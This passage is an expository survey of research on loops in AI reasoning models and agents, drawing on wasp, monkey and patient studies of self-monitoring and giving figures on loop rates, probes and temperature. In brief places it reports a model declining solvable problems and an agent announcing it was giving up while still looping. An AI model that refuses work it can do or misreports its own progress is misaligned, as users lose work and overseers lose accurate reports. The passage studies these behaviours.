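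*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined whether reflection changes the answers of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. The study marked every point where a model reached a possible answer and treated the text after the first such point as reflection. More than 90% of reflections did not change the answer. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but improved accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

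Kang and colleagues then tested what models learn from text that contains reflection. They cut off worked solutions after the first, second and later possible answers, up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on the solutions with the most reflection scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain and correcting mistakes for only 0.3, so the models had learned very little about noticing when they were wrong.

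Reflection may still be useful despite these figures, because a good check should leave a correct first answer alone. The study also excludes anything that happens before the first possible answer, which is when a stuck model would need to change its approach. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) found that models that write such phrases are less likely to collapse into repetition on difficult problems. But these models may differ from others in many ways, so the phrases may not be the reason.

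In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) test individual reasoning steps more directly. They slightly alter the numbers in one step and measure how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. They do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too. The step's score is the average size of the two changes. For example, if confidence falls from 90% to 88% in one case and from 30% to 20% in the other, the step scores 0.06. Steps that score 0.005 or less have almost no effect, and the researchers call them decorative.

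On a standard set of competition problems, about 35% of the steps written by the 2026 model Kimi-K2.6 were decorative, as were nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B. In some of these steps, the model appeared to check its own work. In one example, the researchers changed earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. In another, the model followed the check and recovered the right answer, so the same kind of sentence can affect the answer in some cases and not others. The method is limited for studying loops because a sentence such as "Let me try another way" contains no numbers to alter, so the test can measure only the calculations around it.

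Other researchers have added or removed the phrases. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) describes models that received a chain of reasoning with a planted mistake, followed by "Wait,". When the word led a model to reflect explicitly, the model did about as well as when it was told that there was a mistake; otherwise, it did no better than without the word. So the word can help, but the researchers had inserted it where they knew something was wrong. Models can also write it when nothing is wrong, and a phrase that gets a model out of one loop may start another. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) warns that such words can draw a model into repeated and unnecessary checking.

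### A table of every response

All these systems fail in some situations, and their failures help reveal how they work. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would never fail. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour, and the machine finds each reply by looking up the conversation so far. It would converse as well as a person, but Block concluded that it would have no intelligence of its own, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

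The same argument applies to loops. A machine could choose its actions from a table that lists every possible history of actions and results up to some length, with a good next action for each. For a history that loops, the entry might be "I'm going round in circles, so I'll try something else". The machine would pass any behavioural test short enough for the table to cover, but nothing in it would represent repetition, because the table would store looping histories in the same way as all the others.

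Such a table could never exist. If each action can have 10 different results, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible histories after 100 actions, again far more than there are atoms to store them. Block knew that his machine was physically impossible but did not think it mattered, because he was attacking the idea that intelligence simply *is* the ability to behave in certain ways, and a counterexample to that only has to be conceivable. The impossibility matters a great deal for judging a real machine, an argument the computer scientist Stuart Shieber developed in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). If a machine of limited size responds well to a long series of situations that nobody could have predicted, it must be working out its responses from something more general than a list.

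That something could still be a very simple rule. OpenDev's detector takes only a few lines of code, and it catches exact repeats even of calls its developers didn't anticipate. So a new situation is a useful test only if a simple rule would get it wrong, as with the reworded printer searches or the repeated test runs. The situation must also be new to the machine, and a language model may have seen a published test during training.

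### Degrees of scripting

It is therefore more useful to ask how scripted a response is than whether it is scripted. The best measure is how closely the response tracks real loops in new situations. Suppose an agent changes course in 80% of loops but also in 75% of similar cases where repetition is productive. It is mostly reacting to repetition, or changing course at random. An agent that changes course in 60% of loops and 5% of the productive cases escapes less often, but its behaviour is much better evidence of recognition.

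On this measure, a step limit does badly because it stops useful and useless work alike. A hash detector follows exact loops perfectly and reworded ones not at all. The reflections that Kang and colleagues studied don't seem to follow difficulty well, as models reflected *more* on easy problems than on hard ones. (*Understanding Aha Moments* reports that human-like phrases become more common as problems get harder, but it doesn't look only at what follows the first answer.)

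The agents trained with DeLoop fall somewhere in between, even though their training used a rule that recognises only exact repeats. Before training, 29.9% of Qwen3-8B's repeated actions on CodeGym gave new information. Afterwards, 69.8% of the remaining repeats did, so the training had mainly removed the useless ones. Some of the improvement carried over to other kinds of task. The share of runs with loops fell from 22.4% to 6.4% on a test of web research, but only from 64.9% to 54.5% for the larger Qwen3-32B on simulated household tasks. The agents had learned more than a fixed response to CodeGym, but they still missed most of the loops in the household tasks.

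## How self-monitoring was tested in animals and people

Biologists and psychologists were trying to distinguish flexible from scripted behaviour long before AI agents existed. Animals cannot explain what they do, and people often explain their own behaviour wrongly, so researchers had to design experiments in which self-monitoring would visibly change behaviour. The usual account of one of the most widely repeated results, about a wasp in a loop, is misleading.

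### The digger wasp

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* stings a cricket to paralyse it and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes in alone, then comes out and pulls it inside. In an 1879 book, the French naturalist Henri Fabre described moving the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was in the burrow. She brought it back to the entrance and went in alone again. Fabre repeated this forty times with the same wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

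The story became famous through Hofstadter, who coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical, and through the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the story for thirty years. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it to the engineer Dean Wooldridge, whom both had quoted. Wooldridge had told it in 1963 as a fact about all *Sphex* wasps. His likely source was *The Science of Life*, a 1931 work for general readers. The same paragraph there reports that the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham had tried the test on another wasp, which eventually dragged her prey straight in. Wooldridge left this out. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check.

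Fabre himself had found exceptions. In a second colony of the same species, the wasps changed their behaviour after a few rounds, but he decided that they were a gifted minority. The later results that Keijzer collected vary just as much:

| Year | Species | Repeats before the wasp pulled her prey straight in |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | At most 7, in one wasp tested three times |
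| 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 |
| 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | At most 3 or 4 |
| 1959 | *Podalonia affinis* | 15, in a single trial |
| 1979 | *Sphex cognatus* | "Several" |

The most systematic study is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She tested 31 wasps and moved each one's prey to up to 15 different places. Twelve wasps repeated their visit all 15 times, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

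These wasps may all have been alike, even though some finished and others broke out of the loop. If every wasp had a 4% chance of changing her behaviour on each round, she would get through 15 rounds unchanged about 54% of the time, since 0.96<sup>15</sup> is about 0.54. Of the 22 wasps that either finished or broke out, 12 (55%) finished. Even forty repeated rounds, as Fabre saw, do not show that a wasp cannot escape, because a wasp with a 5% chance of escape per round would last that long about one time in eight.

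By the same calculation, chance alone could have produced the ten escapes, so they are not evidence of recognition. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends, who saw the loops of up to 20 repeats, also explained the escapes without recognition. He thought that each of a wasp's internal states makes a certain set of actions available, and that a wasp in the state for drawing in prey tends to repeat the usual sequence but can switch to another action from the same set.

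The wasps may not have been making a mistake. Walter Teschner, who carried out the 1959 tests, noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round, so that they come out head first and can grab the prey. A wasp that skipped the visit would need another way to turn. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly adaptive, because prey easily gets stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Prey can also slide away on sandy slopes without an experimenter moving it. One of Teschner's wasps lost her caterpillar this way six times. The seventh time, she dragged it above the hole, held it back with her legs while she turned, and pulled it in.

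### Animals that can decline a test

Since the 1990s, psychologists have used a more controlled method, in which they give an animal a difficult task and the option to skip it. An animal that can tell how well it is doing should skip the task mainly when it would otherwise fail.

J. David Smith and colleagues published the first of these experiments in 1995. They trained a bottlenose dolphin to press one paddle after a tone of 2,100 hertz and another after any lower tone, down to 1,200 hertz, as Robert Hampton describes in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009). The dolphin made more mistakes as the lower tones came closer to 2,100 hertz. The researchers then added a third paddle, which replaced the current trial with an easy one. The dolphin seldom pressed it after the lowest tones and pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 hertz.

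In 1998, Smith and colleagues tested memory instead of hearing. Monkeys saw four random shapes one after another, then a single shape, and could either report whether it had been among the four or decline the test. Like people, they remembered the first and last items best, and they declined more tests on the middle ones. The researchers chose the shapes at random from a set of 101, so the monkeys could not use any particular shape as a sign of a difficult test.

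*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an arctic fox, describes an earlier experiment in which Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace had monkeys bet on their own answers. The monkeys saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine. After answering, but before learning whether they were right, they chose between two symbols. One gave a large reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and the other gave a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the risky symbol more often when they had answered correctly.

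In a 2001 experiment, Hampton let two rhesus monkeys choose whether to take a memory test before they saw it. Each monkey studied a picture and, after a delay, could either take the test, which was to pick that picture out from several, or decline it. A correct answer earned a favourite food, while declining earned a less attractive food for certain. On other trials, the monkey had to take the test.

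The forced trials provide a necessary baseline. If a monkey remembers the picture 60% of the time and otherwise guesses among four, it will get 70% of forced tests right. It will also get 70% of its chosen tests right if it declines tests at random, but all of them right if it declines exactly when it has forgotten. Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones. They also declined more often after longer delays, and declined the great majority of tests when Hampton had shown them no picture to remember. One monkey met all his criteria for detecting a missing memory, and the other met all but one.

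### Simpler explanations

An animal could pass many of these tests without any access to its own uncertainty. Hampton describes three ways it might do so:

- It learns that certain stimuli are unrewarding. The dolphin may simply have learned to press the third paddle after tones near 2,100 hertz.
- It reacts to its own outward behaviour. Animals hesitate when they don't know what to do, and they could learn to opt out whenever they have hesitated.
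- It opts out by default. When the task and the way out appear together, an animal with no strong tendency towards any answer is more likely to press something else.

His comparison of the four experiments shows how much the design matters:

| Experiment | Learned stimuli | Own hesitation | Opting out by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin and tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys and lists | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
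| Monkeys and bets | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Monkeys choosing before the test | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, raise a different objection. They accept that monkeys make flexible decisions and don't just follow learned habits, but argue that these decisions are about the task, not the monkey's own mind. In a typical experiment, a wrong answer leads to a dull time-out, while opting out leads straight to the next trial. A monkey that expects both answers to fail will therefore prefer to opt out. It has to weigh the risk, but it does not need the thought "I am uncertain". Similarly, you might carry a full cup with both hands because a spill seems likely, without thinking about your own state of mind.

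Some evidence fits this account well. Capuchin monkeys rarely opted out when they had two possible answers, and some researchers concluded that capuchins lack metacognition. Carruthers suggested that they might just mind risk less, since guessing between two answers succeeds half the time. When researchers offered six possible answers, so that guessing succeeded less than 20% of the time, capuchins began to opt out more sensibly.

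Carruthers and Williams also cite an experiment with autistic and non-autistic people. The participants did an opt-out task like the monkeys' and separately reported how confident they were in their answers. If both tasks drew on the same self-knowledge, people who did well on one should have tended to do well on the other, but the correlation was close to zero. The autistic participants did as well as the others on the opt-out task but worse on the confidence reports. This is decent evidence that opting out does not require the ability behind spoken reports of confidence. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge that it doesn't exclude a separate, wordless kind of self-monitoring.

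### Transfer, timing and the brain

Researchers have answered these objections in three main ways. The first is to move animals to new tasks. Kornell and colleagues trained monkeys to bet on their perceptual judgements and then gave them memory tests. The monkeys continued to bet sensibly, so they had not merely learned which images were difficult. But a habit of betting low after a slow answer could also explain this result, because monkeys answer slowly when either kind of task is hard.

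If the monkey must choose whether to take the test before it appears, it cannot use its own hesitation over the answers as a cue. Hampton tentatively concluded that his monkeys were probably checking their own memories, and Hampton (2019) still thought that some monkey metacognition appears to rest on introspection. A first-order explanation remains possible, though. The monkey may try to recall the picture, retrieve nothing and find the test unlikely to bring a reward, without representing that it has forgotten.

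Brain recordings can show whether an animal carries a signal about its own accuracy. In *Neural Correlates, Computation and Behavioural Impact of Decision Confidence*, Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008) had rats smell a mixture of two odours and go left or right depending on which was stronger. While the rats waited for a possible reward, many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, fired at different rates after right and wrong choices, even when the mixture was the same. In a version where the rats could abandon the wait and start again, they did so more often after a wrong choice.

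These neurons responded to more than the difficulty of the smell, but Kepecs and colleagues showed that a simple calculation could produce the signal. Suppose the mixture is 60% odour A. If sensory noise makes it seem like 66%, the rat chooses correctly, and its estimate is 16 points from the dividing line at 50%. If it seems like 48%, the rat chooses wrongly, and its estimate is only 2 points from the line. The distance from the line therefore indicates how likely the choice is to be right. The rat's brain could compute this distance from the evidence for the decision, without a concept of a self that made it.

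*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews studies in which researchers temporarily switched off parts of monkeys' frontal cortex. The monkeys became worse at judging their memories, although the memories were unaffected. In another study, monkeys used their reaction time as a cue to confidence only when researchers had disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex, which suggests that they normally had a better cue. Such results are hard to explain if confidence is just a by-product of doing the task, and they support the existence of a separate monitoring process.

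Monkeys' confidence can also be wrong in systematic ways. In one study discussed by Subias and colleagues, monkeys' confidence varied with the contrast of the pictures, but their accuracy did not. The reviewers take this as further evidence of metacognition because people have similar illusions. It also suggests that the monkeys partly inferred how good their memories were from how clear the pictures looked.

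Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. Carruthers's objection still holds in part, because one process can monitor another without representing it. His example is attention, which tracks what is relevant among the things we see but does not represent our seeing. The objection also applies to loops. An animal that stops pressing a lever that does not work may have learned only a fact about the world, that the lever does not work. An animal that tried several different methods, all useless, and then stopped switching among them would provide better evidence of recognition.

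### People who explain themselves wrongly

Unlike monkeys, people can be asked why they changed course, but their answers are often wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson discuss an older study by the psychologist Norman Maier about getting unstuck. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord, set it swinging and catch it while holding the other.

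When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion. Many found the solution within 45 seconds, but when he asked how they had thought of the solution, most did not mention his hint. Some said it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging through trees. In another version, Maier also gave a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord, and people who saw both hints credited the useless one.

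Maier's participants got past an impasse and knew it, but their sincere explanations left out the cause. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases rely on plausible theories about what influences behaviour, and found that outsiders given only a description of the situation often gave the same explanations. This supports the inference view of self-knowledge, at least for the *causes* of behaviour. It also weakens one argument for metacognition in monkeys, which is that people who do the same tasks report opting out because they felt uncertain. Carruthers and Williams point out that the feeling need not have caused the choice.

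### Patients who know the error and repeat it

The opposite failure occurs in people who know they are making a mistake but cannot stop. Neuropsychologists call such inappropriate repetition *perseveration* and often measure it with the Wisconsin card sorting test. The cards show shapes that differ in colour, form and number. The patient matches each card to one of four reference cards, and the examiner says only whether the match is right. If the rule is colour, a card with two red stars belongs with the red reference card. After ten correct matches in a row, the examiner changes the rule without warning, perhaps to form.

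Most healthy people soon notice that colour no longer works and try something else. In the 1960s, Brenda Milner studied people who had undergone brain surgery and showed that many patients with frontal lobe damage keep sorting by colour even after being told repeatedly that they are wrong. Some patients can say that they are sorting wrongly, yet still place the next card by the same rule. They may only be repeating what the examiner told them, so the statement is stronger evidence of monitoring when they make it before the examiner responds.

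A similar gap appears in healthy children. Zelazo, Frye and Rapus (1996), in *An Age-Related Dissociation Between Knowing Rules and Using Them*, asked three-year-olds to sort cards by one feature, such as colour, and then to switch to another, such as shape. Many answered questions about the new rule correctly but kept sorting by the old one.

A patient who says "wrong" and repeats the error has monitored the behaviour well enough to describe it. This falls short of recognition because the knowledge does not control how the patient sorts. A test that relied on speech would therefore overstate the patient's recognition, while counting only escapes from the loop would miss that the patient knows the response is wrong.

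### Rules that carry over to any system

These experiments suggest several rules for testing whether an animal, a person or a machine recognises its loops:

1. Run many trials with many rounds each, and record when every escape happens. A constant chance of escape per round suggests luck. A chance that rises with the evidence of failure is more interesting, although fatigue could cause the same rise.
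2. Find out whether repeating is really a mistake from the subject's position, and include similar cases in which it is the right thing to do.
3. On some trials, make the subject continue. Otherwise there is no way to know whether the attempts it abandoned would have failed.
4. Vary what the subject is meant to be monitoring and hold its surroundings constant, as Hampton did by leaving out the picture. For loops, this means presenting the same situation after different histories.
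5. Change the materials without rewarding the subject for the right response during the test, so that it cannot learn the response there.
6. Offer the way out at a different moment from the task, so that the subject does not take it merely for want of an answer.
7. Treat what the subject says about its behaviour as a separate measurement, and test its explanation by changing the supposed cause.
8. If possible, disrupt the suspected monitoring process, and check that the subject can still do the task itself.

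## Experiments on loops in written reasoning

Loops are easier to study in a reasoning model than in a wasp, because the model writes out its working before it answers. Researchers can give it the same problem many times, read every step and record its hidden states as it works. They have found clear traces of loops inside the model, but far less evidence that it uses these traces to get out of a loop.

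### How a model gets stuck

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. If a page contains the same sentence ten times, an eleventh copy is a good guess, whether the page is a song or a corrupted file. When the model wrote those copies itself, it can get stuck in a loop, because each new copy makes the next one more probable.

A model can learn this habit from very little training data. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained small models on an artificial task and made one training example in a thousand a pure loop. The models behaved normally at first, but after a few rounds of a loop, the probability of another round climbed towards 100%. In models trained without the pure loops, that probability stayed roughly constant.

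Duan and colleagues observed a similar change in a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. The model's uncertainty about the next token rises and falls during normal reasoning, but drops almost to zero when a loop begins. With each round of the loop, the hidden states for the same word also grow more alike, until they are nearly identical.

Part of the cause is *attention*, the mechanism a model uses to weigh earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Most of the weight falls on the first few tokens of the context and the most recent ones, a pattern Duan and colleagues call V-shaped. This works well in ordinary writing, but in a loop the recent tokens are all copies, so the model draws mainly on the text it is already repeating.

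In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why this pattern can be so stable even as the context grows. Many models represent a token's position by its distance from other tokens. If the text repeats every 20 tokens, the next token has nearly the same tokens before it, at the same distances, as the token 20 places earlier did. The attention scores are therefore nearly the same, and the model is likely to write the same token again.

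### Telling a loop from a restatement

Some repetition in written reasoning is useful, such as copying an equation again before using it. Researchers need a rule to distinguish such repetition from a loop, and their results depend heavily on the rule they choose.

Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens (words or word pieces) appears at least 20 times. By this rule, the model QwQ-32B looped in 4% of its responses when it always chose the most probable token. With a looser rule of 10 tokens appearing 10 times, the figure was 49%. The researchers read responses that only the looser rule had flagged, and nearly all were harmless, such as one that kept using the same algebraic expression.

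In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) checked their loop detector against human judgements of 81 outputs. It flags an output if a short passage repeats at the end or if four identical lines appear in a row. The human judges agreed with about 88% of its flags, and it found 82% of the loops they had identified.

Rules like these miss loops in which the wording changes. *NeuReasoner* (2026) instead has a second language model judge the reasoning. This model is instructed to flag three or more successive steps that, for example, rewrite one equation in different forms or switch between two methods without ruling anything out. A long derivation does not count as a loop if it is making progress.

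*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between useful reflection, excessive reflection and looping. In this scheme, useful reflection contributes to the solution and ends in a definite answer, while a loop repeats identical content until the model reaches its length limit. These labels depend partly on how the response ends, information that isn't available to the model while it is still writing.

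Exact repetition may also be a small part of the problem. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, asked models to reach a target number by arithmetic on a few given numbers. In 30–40% of the failures, the model kept proposing new attempts without end. Exact loops made up only 13% of failures on the easiest problems and 2% on the hardest. Most of the remaining failures were plausible solutions with a hidden error.

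### How often reasoning models loop

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, with 100 problems for each of seven tasks. Three tasks are calculations to hundreds of digits: square roots, long division and Newton's method, which finds a root by repeatedly improving a guess. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, logical paradoxes, and finding a path through a grid with obstacles. The prompts include an instruction to write out every step.

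| Model | Loops on LoopBench | Loops on a 2025 mathematics contest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 30.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with thinking | 5.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with thinking | 4.7% | 0% |

The commercial models ran with their makers' default settings, so the comparison with the others is only approximate. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 date from 2025, but some newer models still loop under some conditions. Lazaridis and colleagues asked the smallest of Google's Gemma 4 models to list the 88 constellations, and it looped in seven of eight attempts. In one attempt, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and the remaining 41 were all "Volans". Zhang and colleagues used inputs meant to cause loops and recorded them in 29% of responses from Qwen3.6-27B and 37% from GLM-4.7-Flash. They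 note that spontaneous loops are relatively rare.

The LoopBench totals combine two kinds of loop. In a *numerical loop*, the model repeats a string of digits for more than 500 tokens. All types of model do this, but this definition may sometimes count a correct answer as a loop. For example, one sample problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer has 700 zeros after the decimal point.

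In a *statement loop*, the model repeats sentences. Statement loops are better evidence that a model is stuck, and they occur mainly in models trained to reason. They affected 44.9% of responses from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but less than 3% of responses from each open model without reasoning training.

### Errors in learning

Several of the models that loop most are *distilled*. Each is a smaller model (the student) that learned to imitate the written reasoning of a larger one (the teacher). Pipis and colleagues compared students and teachers on 60 contest problems, with every model always choosing the most probable token. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned perfectly would loop no more than its teacher, so the difference must come from errors in what it learned. The student also looped more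 on hard problems than on easy ones (51% against 13%).

To see how such errors cause loops, the researchers trained small networks to navigate a simple map. A path leads from the start to a hub, where it splits into five branches, one of which ends at the goal. In the training examples, the walker at the hub takes the correct branch 70% of the time and returns to the start the other 30%.

Going back is easy to learn, but choosing the right branch is hard because nothing at the hub marks it. A network that cannot tell the branches apart will divide the 70% probability of going forward equally among them, giving each 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then the most probable single move, even though the examples go forward more often. If the examples go back with probability *p* and there are *n* branches that the network cannot tell apart, each branch gets (1 − *p*)/*n*, so going back is more likely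 to be the most probable move when there are more such branches.

### What temperature cures

Sampling temperature determines what happens next. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most probable token. At any higher temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the confused network at the hub, this gives:

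| Temperature | Back to the start | Right branch | Wrong branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 42% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 56% |

At temperature 0, the network moves back and forth between the start and the hub forever. A higher temperature gets it out of this loop, but even at temperature 1 it takes the right branch only 14% of the time. A network that had learned perfectly would take it 70% of the time.

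The networks Pipis and colleagues trained could also use the history of their walk, so they did not follow this table exactly, but they failed in much the same way. At temperature 0 they reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, fewer than the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. Networks trained on examples that included some exploration of wrong branches did better, reaching the goal in 72% of cases at temperature 1. They still needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

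Raising the temperature works much better when the errors are small. In a second version of the task, the walker in the examples chose a branch at random on each visit to the hub and returned to the start if the branch was wrong. The networks learned almost equal probabilities for the five branches, but the branch with a slightly higher probability usually stayed the same from one visit to the next. At temperature 0 they therefore kept choosing the same one or two branches and reached the goal in 44% of cases. At higher temperatures they reached it in about 99%, and at temperature 1 they took no more steps than a perfect learner. Changing the examples so that the walker slightly favoured untried branches also removed the loops, even at temperature 0.

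In real reasoning models, temperature has mixed effects. Duan and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looped on 92% of LoopBench at temperature 0.1 and 19% at temperature 1. Its statement loops fell from 61% to 4%, and its numerical loops fell from 31% to 15%. In Phi-4-reasoning, however, numerical loops rose from 20% to 39%. The researchers also let the models choose from more candidate tokens at the higher temperatures, so temperature may not explain the whole change.

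Pipis and colleagues also looked at what a model does after it avoids a loop. They stopped OpenThinker3-1.5B just before it got stuck on a contest problem and had it continue 50 times at temperature 0.7. One continuation contained a useful insight, compared with 34 of 50 when the teacher model continued from the same text. At temperature 1, the student's count rose to eight. Like the cleaning robot that flips a coin, a model at a high temperature can leave a loop without detecting it.

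A *repetition penalty*, which makes tokens less probable once the model has used them, also fails to distinguish loops from useful repetition. Lazaridis and colleagues found that a strong penalty reduced loops but spoiled computer code, which has to repeat commands. One model replaced the command "writeln!" with "writable!", which does not exist.

### Going in circles before the words repeat

A model can be stuck well before it repeats itself word for word. Duan and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 groups by the similarity of these averages. Before a statement loop, the model began to cycle through the same few groups while its wording still varied. Typical sentences were "Wait, let me think differently" and "This is getting too complicated."

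The researchers used this to predict loops. Their method scores each sentence by how closely its hidden states resemble those in a loop, and keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed their normal level. If the total stays high for several sentences, the method raises an alarm. Across eight models, it caught 64–76% of statement loops before the text repeated, on average 36 to 52 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms in 24–34% of normal responses.

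This method would be a poor guide in ordinary use, where loops are less common. If 50 of 1,000 responses go on to loop, and the method catches 76% of them but raises a false alarm in 28% of the others, it will give 38 correct warnings and 266 false ones. A model that abandoned its approach at every warning would mostly be abandoning sound reasoning.

Phrases like "I think I cannot solve it", which often come just before a loop, are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In one example from Duan and colleagues, Qwen3-32B had to work out which of twelve people were telling the truth. It solved the puzzle by finding both answers that fitted all the statements, but then wrote "I'm at a loss", reasoned that such a puzzle should have only one answer, concluded that it must have made a mistake and proposed another approach. It repeated this passage over and over, so its statement that it was stuck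 and its plan to try something else became part of the loop.

A model can even escape a loop with a convincing explanation that is wrong. Pipis and colleagues describe how OpenThinker3-1.5B tried to count certain eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, remarked on it and started again, then repeated the mistake several more times. It escaped the loop by replacing a correct equation with a false one, and wrote "Ah! So my earlier mistake was not including the E term." A reader who saw only that sentence would probably credit the model with an insight. The contradiction it had detected was also a first-order problem, an error in the mathematics. To recognise the loop, the model would have had to register that it had reached the same contradiction before.

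### Information present and information used

The probes that Duan and colleagues trained are the most striking evidence that models carry information about their loops. Even a linear probe, which just multiplies each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight and adds the results, could tell looping from normal reasoning. Across all the models they tested, the probes were right 95–100% of the time. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a similar probe on the hidden states at the blank lines between paragraphs. For one model it was right 78–94% of the time, depending on the problems and the temperature. They conclude that models are "self-aware" when trapped in a loop.

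This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. A hypothetical model's hidden state could contain just two numbers, one that determines the next token and another that is 1 during a loop and 0 otherwise. A probe could use the second number to detect loops perfectly, but changing that number would not affect the model's output because nothing in the model uses it. Real models may also contain information about loops that has no effect on their output.

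The probes may also be detecting something simpler than a lack of progress. A model in a loop is copying recent text and assigns a very high probability to its next token, and either could make its hidden states distinctive. Duan and colleagues compared loops with normal reasoning, not with useful repetition, so their probes might respond just as strongly to a copied refrain. And since the researchers identified loops from the text, a program that compared sentences could detect them without access to the model.

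Alternatively, the model may be using the information, but in the wrong way. Its rising confidence during a loop suggests that earlier repetitions lead it to continue the pattern instead of changing its approach.

Models sometimes escape a loop. Xie and colleagues write that a model is unlikely to free itself once a loop has begun, which fits their results at temperature 0, where 82–98% of the paragraphs that one model wrote after that point were repeats. At temperature 0.6, only 14% of the same model's paragraphs were repeats on contest mathematics and 22% on another set of mathematics problems, so in many cases it must have gone on to write something new. Chance could explain this, as it could for the wasps, and the study did not test whether the model was responding to the loop.

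Strict definitions of a loop exclude responses in which the model stops repeating itself early, where recognition would be most likely to show. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping only if some text in it appears at least 20 times, so they would not count one in which the model repeats a passage three times and then changes course.

A model stuck in a loop can often finish its reasoning when something outside it intervenes, even though it had not stopped on its own. Duan and colleagues interrupted statement loops with a sentence that told the model to conclude and give its answer. The models finished reasoning within about 4,000 more tokens in 58–82% of cases, though their answers were not necessarily right. Xie and colleagues cut off the repeated text and prompted the model to finish, which made responses up to 57% shorter and changed accuracy by less than three percentage points.

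### Asking the model

None of these probe experiments involved asking the model whether it was looping. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines introspection by what a probe can extract, "not by anything the model reports". "Looped" in the title refers to the models' design, which passes hidden states through the same layers several times. Before the model had committed to an answer, the probe could rank a correct answer above a wrong one about 76% of the time. The model's token probabilities did so only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The hidden states therefore contained information about success that the token probabilities barely reflected.

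To make a similar comparison for loops, researchers would pause a model at various points, ask it whether it was going in circles, and compare its answers with the probe's. If the probe detected a loop and the model answered no, the model would contain the information but be unable to report it. If both detected the loop, a second model would need to read the same text to show whether the first had any advantage over an outside reader. Asking the question might also break the loop, so the researchers would have to ask a copy of the model and let the original continue.

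The arithmetic experiments by Guan and colleagues come closest to asking a model whether it is stuck. Without special instructions, the models almost never declined a problem. When the prompt encouraged them to admit that they could not solve it, Qwen3-32B declined all the problems beyond its ability at the easiest level but only about 30% at the hardest. It also declined up to 10% of the problems it could usually solve. The researchers then trained another model, Qwen3-14B, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Training reduced the share of its failures that were wrong answers, rather than refusals, from 78.6% to 1%.

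Saying that a problem is too hard is different from recognising a loop. An agent may say this and keep looping, like one in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) that kept announcing that it was giving up. A model can also be stuck on a problem well within its ability, as Qwen3-32B was after finding both answers to the puzzle about the twelve people.

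## Experiments on agents that repeat their actions

Loops in an agent's actions leave a clearer record than loops in written reasoning, because each click or command is a separate step with a visible result. Researchers can count how often an agent repeats itself and check whether it still finishes its task. Finding out why an agent stopped looping is much harder.

### Loops in Wikipedia races

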